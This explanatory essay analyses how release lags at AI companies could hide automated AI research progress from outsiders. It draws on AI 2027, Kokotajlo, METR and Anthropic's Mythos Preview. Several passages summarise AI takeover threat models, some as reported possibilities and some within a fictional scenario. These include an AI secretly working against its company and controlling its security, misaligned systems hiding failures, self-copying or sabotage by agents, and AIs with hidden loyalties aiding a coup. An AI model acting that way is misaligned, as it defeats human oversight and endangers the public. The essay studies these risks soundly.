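# Automated AI research that is gradual inside a lab and sudden to outsiders

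## The argument, and how a release delay turns steady progress into a jump

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use their newest models internally before they sell access to them. Some of that use is for AI research, such as writing training software, running experiments and analysing the results. If the models speed up this research, each generation helps to build the next, and a company can get well ahead of anything its customers have tried. Its staff would see the models improve month by month. Outsiders see only what the company releases or reports, so they would see the same progress late and in large steps.

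Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some might stay there for their whole working life. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, turns this into a warning about safety policy. An AI in use inside a company builds a more capable successor, the essay argues, so a rule that delays public release without slowing the work inside only widens the distance between the two. Step by step, the argument runs:

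1. A developer's best models go to work inside the company before anyone else can use them.
2. Those models speed up AI research, including the research that produces their successors.
3. Release to the public, and disclosure to anyone outside, come later.
4. So outsiders see a jump where insiders saw a slope.

The conclusion also depends on progress inside the company having been gradual, which the first three steps don't guarantee.

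### What counts as inside, outside and late

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A slightly wider definition fits the argument better, in which a company deploys a model internally whenever its own staff or software use it, whether or not customers ever get it. The release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its general availability, so early access for a few chosen partners does not end it. AI Futures Notes treats such programmes as a separate category, on the grounds that they lack most of the benefits to society of a full release.

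The public, regulators and rival developers learn about a company's models in different ways. The public learns mainly from the models it can use. Regulators may hear earlier if a law or an agreement obliges the company to report, but they may hear nothing about a model that never goes on sale. Rival developers study each other's products and publications and can compare them with their own models. One model therefore has one release lag but several disclosure lags. A disclosure lag is the time between an internal fact or event and a given outsider learning of it from the company. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model in use inside the company and the best model on sale.

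### Why gradual progress was supposed to be visible

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the best-known case that the transition to very powerful AI will be gradual. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. An AI only slightly worse than a world-changing one would already change a great deal, so very large effects should come before enormous ones. As a test, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces this prediction and reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

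World output, though, measures what people produce for use and sale, so a weaker system adds little to it while it is used only inside a laboratory to help design a stronger one. Christiano's argument combines a technical claim, that weaker versions come earlier, with an economic one, that those versions already matter. The economic claim depends on the weaker versions reaching the economy. That is a safe assumption in most industries, because a firm with a valuable product wants to sell it, but a company that can automate AI research has a reason to wait. According to Stix and colleagues, the labour that an AI company would most like to automate is that of its own researchers, the scarcest and most valuable it has, and the company furthest ahead would gain most from doing so. Each model could then be a small improvement on the last, as Christiano expected, while outsiders would see a jump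 because several models were never released. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast, only the leading company and a few senior officials witness the intelligence explosion.

Gradual progress can look abrupt even without secrecy. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part can grow for a long time before it shows in the total. If an AI sector starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest stands still, total output rises by 1% in the first year and by about 14% in the fifth, though the sector's growth rate never changes. A release delay adds to this effect.

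### How much a lag hides

Estimating the gap requires a scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation at its core:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope α governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the pool of results, so a model ranks high if it does well on benchmarks where other strong models do badly. This lets Epoch compare two models that nobody ran on the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,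 released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

A difference of a few ECI points visibly changes benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the expected score is 25% for a model with an ECI of 140, 48% at 145 and 72% at 150. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, so the same ten points raise the expected score only from 39% to 59%. A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability and worse on one that uses images. If a company's internal model were unusually good at research engineering, its ECI would understate its advantage for automating AI research.

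As for the pace, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the improvement of the best models at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. A later Epoch AI estimate, which starts from the first reasoning models in September 2024, is 14. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) With 15 as the working figure, the gap follows from one multiplication:

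gap = rate of progress × lag

At 15 points a year, a four-month lag hides 5 points of progress. If the pace inside the company doubles and the lag stays the same, the hidden progress grows to 10 points after four months at the faster pace. If the lag also doubles, the hidden progress reaches 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which the industry took more than thirteen months to cover.

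Some measures of capability grow by doubling. One is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that its doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. On such a measure, the best public model's value equals the best internal model's value times 2^(−lag / doubling time). With a four-month lag, the public model has half the internal model's time horizon if the doubling time is four months, and a quarter if it is two months.

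| Pace inside | Release lag | ECI points hidden | Doubling time | Public share of internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 5 | 4 months | 1/2 |
| 30 points a year | 4 months | 10 | 2 months | 1/4 |
| 30 points a year | 8 months | 20 | 2 months | 1/16 |
| 150 points a year | 4 months | 50 | 12 days | about 1/1,000 |

The ECI columns and the doubling columns show much the same gap in different units. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed multiple of task length.

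The bottom row, the case that alarms people, assumes a progress multiplier of ten, meaning that AI progress runs ten times as fast with AI help as it would without. A four-month lag then hides forty months of progress at the old pace. Forty months is the time from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026. In this scenario, the company still releases its models as promptly as before and is no more secretive.

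A lag alone does not make a jump, however. Suppose a company released every small improvement exactly four months after its staff began to use it. Outsiders would then see the insiders' curve, unbroken, four months late. The steps come from the spacing of releases:

jump at release = rate of progress × interval between releases

At 15 points a year, a release every four months produces steps of 5 points. If the pace doubles and releases come every eight months, each step is 20 points. The gap between the lab and the public keeps growing between releases. At the original pace, with a four-month lag and four months between releases, the gap is 5 points on the day of a release and 10 just before the next one.

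The jump formula assumes a constant lag. If a company holds a finished model for an extra four months and then releases it, the jump is no larger than it would have been, but the company is further ahead of the model it releases. Outsiders see a large jump if the company later gives up that lead by releasing its current best model instead of the next one in the queue. For example, a company that improves by 30 points a year and has an eight-month lag is at least 20 points ahead of its own public products. If it releases its best model, the public gets that whole gain in a day.

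### Why a trend line through released models is late

Outsiders can plot the models that companies release, draw a line through them and watch for a bend. But the line lags behind progress inside the companies, and the lag is longest when a change has just begun.

Suppose a company releases its models after a four-month lag, and its internal pace doubles on 1 January from 15 points a year to 30. Every model it releases until the end of April predates the change, so the public trend stays straight. By 1 May, the gap between its internal and public models has grown from 5 points to 10. By 1 August, outsiders have seen three months of the faster growth, and the public line has risen 7.5 points since May, 3.75 more than under the old trend. Epoch AI reports 90% intervals of roughly 3 points on either side for the best models in its table, so the change only just becomes visible seven months after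 it happened. By then, the company's internal models are 17.5 points above their January level.

Ho and colleagues tested a formal version of this exercise. They generated artificial benchmark results for a world in which capabilities suddenly start to grow faster, then fitted a line with one break to the best models' results. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. This delay is measured from when accelerated models enter the data, so a four-month release lag brings the total to six or seven months, in line with the example.

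Detection would probably take longer than two to three months in this case. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to a situation where only one company has automated its research. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on conditions. A regulator who wants a lower risk of false alarm before acting has to wait for more releases.

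Epoch AI lists thirteen successive record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. On average, each scored about 2 points higher than the last. Two to three months of data therefore contain only one or two new records, and each improvement is smaller than the uncertainty around it.

The one acceleration in the historical record shows the same delay. On real data, Ho and colleagues' method places a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just under their threshold of two. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024, five months after that break, would still have been somewhat too low for the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that month because it was the least favourable, just as the first reasoning models came out, so it is not a typical case, but an outsider could also happen to make a forecast at such a time.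 Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a companion post, adds that real accelerations may build up continuously rather than at a single break, which would call for other methods. AI research automation, if it works, seems likely to build up this way, with each model helping a little more than the one before.

### What would refute the premises

Companies almost inevitably use their models before releasing them, since somebody has to test them. The empirical claim is that staff use them for serious research, and for long enough before release to matter. This would be false if companies began internal use and public sale at about the same time. AI Futures Notes recommends going further with models that can fully automate AI research, or nearly can, by releasing them to the public before using them for research internally. The first premise would not hold for a company that adopted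 this rule.

The speed-up is harder to establish. Much of the early evidence concerned code. Stix and colleagues mention that AI was already generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. But even if AI writes much of the code, research may barely speed up if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to finish. The doubled pace of progress since 2024 doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links it to reasoning models and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful answers), which human researchers could have brought about unaided. The premise would be doubtful if a company's staff used its models heavily for a year or two and its internal results, for a given amount of computing power,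 improved no faster than before. METR has since tried to measure the effect from inside Anthropic.

Progress inside a lab may itself come in jumps, because a large training run ends on a particular day and a new method can suddenly work after months of failure. In Epoch AI's table, the best model of June 2024 scores 130. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, that September, and it scores 136.6. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months. Outsiders saw a jump, but they can't tell from the release record whether OpenAI's researchers saw gradual progress, because hidden gradual progress and a real jump look the same on a chart of public models. Telling them apart takes dated results from inside the company. If those results were as uneven as the public ones, delay would explain only when outsiders learned of the jump, because researchers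 inside would have seen a jump too.

Lags may also shrink, but as progress speeds up, the gap stays the same size only if the lag falls in proportion. A company that became ten times faster would have to cut a four-month lag to about twelve days. That would leave little time for safety testing, so the gap seems unlikely to stay constant under rapid acceleration, though a moderate speed-up with a somewhat shorter lag is easy to imagine.

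Competition is the most serious obstacle to the argument as it applies to the public. The best model available to the public is the best that any company sells, so if a rival is close behind the leader and releases promptly, the leader can hide only its lead. Using data from late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the spread was four to five months of progress. A leader that withheld everything at that time could have hidden only that much progress before a rival sold an equivalent model, and it would have lost customers in the meantime. Stix and colleagues expect the competitive pressure to reverse as the potential rewards grow, with companies cutting back on external release to keep their advantage. That could happen, but only if the leader's internal models improve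 faster than rivals can match, or if the rivals start holding back too.

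## AI 2027 and the early warnings about secret development

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is the most detailed account of a company pulling ahead out of public view. It follows an invented American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text for general readers. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that a concrete story gives people something to accept or dispute.

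The dates in AI 2027 were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 during the project, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The pace of AI progress through 2027 was closer to the authors' median guess, though they thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

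### OpenBrain's models, inside and outside

OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research. The scenario's progress multiplier covers only better methods, or algorithmic progress. AI 2027 estimates that the other half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about five.

| Model | In use inside | Progress multiplier | What the public can use | Who in the US government knows |
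|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 from early 2026 | Government has the company's assurance that the model refuses malicious requests |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-1-mini | A few dozen officials; security, defence and AI safety bodies get a presentation in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 in June and 25 in August | The same, until Agent-3-mini in July | The President and his advisers, who have seen an early version by May |
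| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Agent-3-mini | Not stated for September; a joint oversight committee from October |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | None given | Agent-3-mini, then Agent-5 in mid-2028 | The committee; Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress from December |

Agent-1 reaches customers within months. OpenBrain then withholds Agent-2, citing its dangers, though the company also wants to focus on internal research. The public gets only a weaker version of Agent-3, at a tenth of the cost. Agent-5 appears in one of the story's two endings, where OpenBrain releases it to the public about seven months after first using it internally.

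AI 2027 gives enough detail to estimate how far the public is behind OpenBrain's internal models at two points. At the start of July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. Nothing better is on sale until OpenBrain responds, so the public is about six months behind. In early October, the best model on sale is Agent-3-mini. If it roughly matches Agent-3 as it was in March, the public is seven months behind.

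In calendar time, the gap has hardly changed, but those months contain far more progress. Suppose each multiplier holds until the next one the authors give. Measured in months of algorithmic progress at the pace without AI help, OpenBrain's hidden lead is then:

January to July: (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (1 × 10) = 28 months

March to October: (3 × 4) + (2 × 10) + (1 × 25) + (1 × 50) = 107 months

If computing power grows at its normal rate and accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress totals 17 months in July and nearly five years in October. Almost all the increase comes from the multiplier.

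Progress inside OpenBrain is mostly gradual. The company updates Agent-2 every day, and by June its researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. But in March, two breakthroughs close together produce Agent-3. One lets models reason in streams of numbers instead of written words. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it far more computation. By September, the human staff can barely follow the work, so even in this scenario, progress stops looking gradual to many insiders before the public sees the jump.

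### How outsiders find out

In AI 2027, the public first learns how far AI has advanced from a product launch. When rivals catch up with its January model, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators have had the model for a week. One of them trains it further on published biological data and finds that it could help amateurs design a bioweapon. People can see that something big is happening, but they disagree about what it is and don't know that Agent-4 exists.

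The public learns of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that the model may be working against the company. Congress responds with subpoenas. Allied governments discover that OpenBrain and Washington have been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it covered only external deployment, so the institute never saw the models OpenBrain kept for internal use. The best-informed outsider is the Chinese government, whose spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and steal Agent-2 in February.

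By October, Agent-4 has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations, and it handles the company's cybersecurity. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind, so executives can argue that a pause would hand China the lead. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a new oversight committee of company and government representatives must judge it quickly. In the darker of the AI Futures Project's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-5 is running by November, and December is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. The leak therefore gives outsiders only about two months to act. The more hopeful ending starts from the same committee, though, and two changed votes would have reversed its decision.

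### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo made the argument without a fictional scenario in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay he published the same month after a year in draft. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030 and that, by default, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know about it for some months. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability. He expects them to wait longer with AGI while they use it to build more powerful systems. Leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

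He expects the White House to know about the secret project, even if the company's motives are bad. A President who learned of it from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. But the White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, since each one might leak. A few dozen people would therefore be responsible for determining whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

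Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a misaligned superhuman system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, while believing that nothing was wrong. Some alignment failures are visible and can be fixed. In others, the system tries to hide the failure, and a single one could be catastrophic once the system has broad access and exceeds human abilities. A well-aligned system would bring a different danger, because the same few people could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid being held accountable.

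He once opposed openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In the essay he reverses this view, arguing that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they are told. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The analogy with the bomb project fits a foreign intelligence service better than a domestic competitor. American companies are unlikely to spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the project, so disclosure could tell them something new. Published results might show a rival which line of research was working and help it raise money, and access to the model would let it train an imitation on the outputs. But investors and people in the industry may already have a fair idea of what is happening,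 while the public and legislators are more likely to dismiss rumours as hype. In that case, disclosure would inform the public more than it helped competitors. The argument depends on how much disclosure would speed up rivals, which nobody in this debate had measured.

Kokotajlo proposes that chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their internal models passed agreed benchmark scores, companies would publish their best internal results. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use internally. Companies would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that the work is not endangering people, and let employees criticise it in public. He does not propose publishing the models' weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. He says he is less sure of his proposals than of the problem. He also concedes that AGI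 would be hard to train in secret if training required learning from millions of customers.

### Dangers that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made a narrower case in January 2025. Most safety policies at the time focused on testing a model before its public release. Carmakers test this way because cars mainly endanger the people who buy and use them. METR argued that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent with unintended goals can sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, possibly during training. Even if the company withdraws the model from sale or stops staff from using it, the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist.

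METR's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion and holds even if AI speeds up research very little. *AI 2027* illustrates the point about theft, since China steals a model that OpenBrain has withheld from the public on safety grounds. METR recommended stronger security and monitoring, better protection for whistleblowers, and testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It accepted that secrecy has some security value, and did not ask companies to announce every capability as soon as they found it.

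In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described how a secret acceleration could affect the balance of power. Their worked example starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that reaching the same performance takes a third of the computing power. They suppose that AI help raises this to nine times a year. A year's progress at the old rate would then take half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but in the terms of *AI 2027* it is a multiplier of two. A multiplier of three would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a year's progress at the old rate would take four months.

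Outsiders have often judged the pace of AI by the size of new data centres and how much computing power companies buy. Stix and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could come almost entirely from better software on hardware a company already owns, so those signs would be missing. The company could then build a vast AI workforce before any regulator reacted, and outcompete human-run firms in almost any industry. In their most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and use it against an elected government. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse. AI systems with hidden loyalties could replace those people, hack automated military equipment or develop weapons in secret.

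The paper presents this as a hypothetical that depends on two conditions. First, outsiders must either have no right to look inside the lab or not use it. The paper's own review of American and European legal texts, however, found wording that could already cover internal use. Second, better software must yield large gains without a matching increase in experiments, which need computing power. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power slows OpenBrain throughout, and its overall speed-up is much smaller than the size of its AI workforce would suggest.

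### Could one company keep it secret?

Sceptics of a secret intelligence explosion point to competition. If several companies are close together, a small lead in intelligence is worth less, because customers can do much of the same work with a cheaper model that is nearly as good. Copying the leader from one or two steps behind is also much cheaper than staying in front. On this view, the leader would not get the sudden rewards the scenario describes. Even if capabilities accelerated, they might do so slowly and predictably enough that nobody would notice a jump.

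Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, conceded part of this. The scenario had placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 they judged the lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months. One reader of their post speculated from release dates that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them. A lag that short would leave little room for the scenario's secret head start.

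At the current pace of 15 ECI points a year, a two-month lead would amount to only 2.5 points of hidden progress. If overall AI progress were five times as fast, as it is at OpenBrain in June 2027, the same lead would amount to 12.5 points. Companies that were level with each other might also all prefer to sell weaker models, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, and keep their strongest for research. They would still have products and revenue, which would partly answer the objection that a secretive company could not raise money.

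Leaks are another obstacle to secrecy, because hundreds of people at a company might notice that its research had sped up. Automation makes leaks less likely. If AI systems do most of the research, few humans need to know the whole picture, and the company can record everything the systems do and erase their memories. A whistleblower without documents might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. Satellite photographs of data centres would not settle the matter either, since a data centre running research agents looks much the same from above as one serving customers. A secret is easier to keep for a few months than for years, so the plausibility of the scenario depends on how fast the research goes.

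### Are the multipliers realistic?

From the start, some readers found Agent-1's abilities believable but did not accept that they would make algorithmic progress 50% faster. The scenario does account for the parts of research that faster coding does not speed up. Agent-3's copies equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, yet they only quadruple OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress.

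The much larger multipliers come later, when the models acquire what AI 2027 calls research taste, the judgement needed to choose good experiments. Agent-4 has a multiplier of 50. It runs as 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Even in the scenario, research taste is hard to train, because feedback takes longer and there is less data. Someone could therefore accept rapid progress in coding and reject everything in the table after Agent-3's first months.

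In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published a grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025, the early part of the scenario. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They reached that figure by grouping the predictions by category, because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which they thought should not dominate the result. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

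AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would be 85% in mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon matched a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but was only two-thirds as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

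The speed-up of AI research, on which the hidden lead depends, was behind the scenario's schedule. In AI 2027, AI makes AI research about 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After the scenario was published, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later Anthropic survey, the median answer from technical staff was that AI had doubled their coding output. Lifland and Kokotajlo take this to imply much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole, because experiments still need computing power. They concluded that their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high, and that the speed-up at the end of that year was about what they had thought it was at the start. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed its score of only 17% on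 this measure mostly to the revised starting point. The trial and the survey covered different people using different tools, so comparing them can't show how quickly the effect was growing.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Their forecasts have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for software engineering. A later update from AI Futures Project shortened the forecasts slightly more.

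## Claude Mythos Preview, and how long models stay inside before release

OpenBrain's hidden lead depends on a release lag of several months, and Kokotajlo expects real companies to wait longer to release their models as the models become more useful for research. Few actual lags are known, because companies announce when customers can use a model but seldom reveal when their own staff started using it. The clearest exception is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which staff started using on 24 February 2026. The public first got a model that capable fifteen weeks later.

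### Lags before 2026

In August 2022, OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. It released the model in March 2023, after seven months of further training and testing. In early 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but he did not specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. If he meant the June version, Anthropic released it two to five months after training; if he meant the October version, the interval was six to nine months. One participant in a forum discussion of these dates judged that the time models spent inside labs before release had been flat or shrinking. All these intervals start from training, so they may overstate how long staff had a model they could use for serious work.

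A company can also keep a model in-house permanently. Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, in late 2024, then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, compares two explanations for the missing release. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Opus performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during training. Bloomberg and The Information reported that several companies were disappointed with their latest large models.

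Understanding AI wrote that both could be true. Large models cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can pass most of a large model's ability to a small one, it has little reason to sell the large one. But OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for access to its strongest model, so some customers would evidently pay for a big improvement. A much better Opus would probably have gone on sale at a high price.

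If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic was already using an unreleased model in 2024 to build its products. That would not have given it much of a hidden lead, because customers received a good part of the benefit through Sonnet.

### Fifteen weeks with Mythos Preview

Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a public account of the model's tests and risks, describes these events.

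Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The same day, it announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use Mythos Preview only for defensive cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used it to do the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

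For the public, the disclosure lag was therefore six weeks. The most capable model Anthropic discussed in a February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. Some outsiders knew earlier, because METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the announcement and a few pilot users had early versions.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a new model rather than a renamed Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic offers the model in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to selected partners, while Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both in response to a government order, and access began to return on 1 July.

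The lag depends on which event counts as public release. It was six weeks to the partner programme on 7 April, fifteen weeks to Fable 5 on 9 June, and eighteen weeks to Fable 5's return on 1 July. Mythos Preview itself still had no public release when AI Futures Notes described it as withheld for "4 months and counting".

Fable 5's release on 9 June is the best date to use for measuring the internal-public gap. The gap concerns capability, so it ends when the public can first use a model at least as good as Mythos Preview, whatever its name. On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos 5 scores 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scores 158.9. The partners' earlier access doesn't count as public access. Anyone who wanted to judge Fable 5 had three days to do so before the government intervened, though people who needed it for their work had to wait until July.

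The public got only restricted access to Fable 5 on 9 June. Its classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, pass work they detect on cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Another classifier covers the development of frontier language models, including the systems for pretraining them and for spreading that training over many machines. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The company expects the classifier to leave most AI research unaffected, but for frontier model development, its staff still had more access than everyone else after the release.

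While it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two weaker models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Both were on the trend line that its models had followed before Mythos Preview, so customers saw no sign of a jump. Anthropic then released the most capable model it had trained. For unrestricted uses, this closed the gap between its internal and public models in a day, though METR's later investigation of the company concerns newer unreleased models.

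### What outsiders saw in April

Outsiders could not test Mythos Preview in April, so they studied a chart in its system card. The chart shows Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which applies Epoch's method to hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these are internal, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To check for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted a line with one break, much as Ho and colleagues had. The size of the acceleration depended heavily on where it put the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3.

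One outside analysis multiplied the larger factor by the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the announcement on 7 April, which gave 8.6 months of normal progress. That estimate is probably too high. At 67.4 points a year, the score would rise 11 points in two months, but on the chart it seems to rise only from about 153 to 161. Those 8 points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace.

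Even the six-month figure is uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish between models at this level. In the June system card, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 156.2 to 162.8, a range nearly as wide as the jump.

Two months is the time between two public events, so it doesn't measure how quickly the models improved inside the company. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview only 19 days after customers got Opus 4.6, but they must have had Opus 4.6 for some time before its release. Customers saw slower progress, with a gain of roughly 10 points in the four months from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which was still about twice the old pace.

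Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, replied that one data point should hardly change anyone's estimate of the trend. He considered four explanations:

- The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a period behind its competitors.
- Anthropic could have used far more computing power than usual for this model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat an increase like that every two months.
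- The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case later models should keep improving quickly.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were working about three times as fast.

Todd thought the first two most plausible. He also cited outside estimates that placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's own index. He acknowledged in a footnote that those estimates came from rescaling Anthropic's scores, so they are not an independent measurement. The rescaling did let people compare the model with those of OpenAI and Google, and Mythos Preview looked less exceptional beside them.

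Fable 5 and Mythos 5 added another data point in June. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, whereas an accelerating trend should have put it further above. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, a rate of about 14 points a year. Anthropic concluded that its trend had shifted upwards once and then continued at the old slope. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, also found results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". The intervals around the two scores overlap too much to rule out a moderate acceleration, but a sustained fourfold one looks unlikely.

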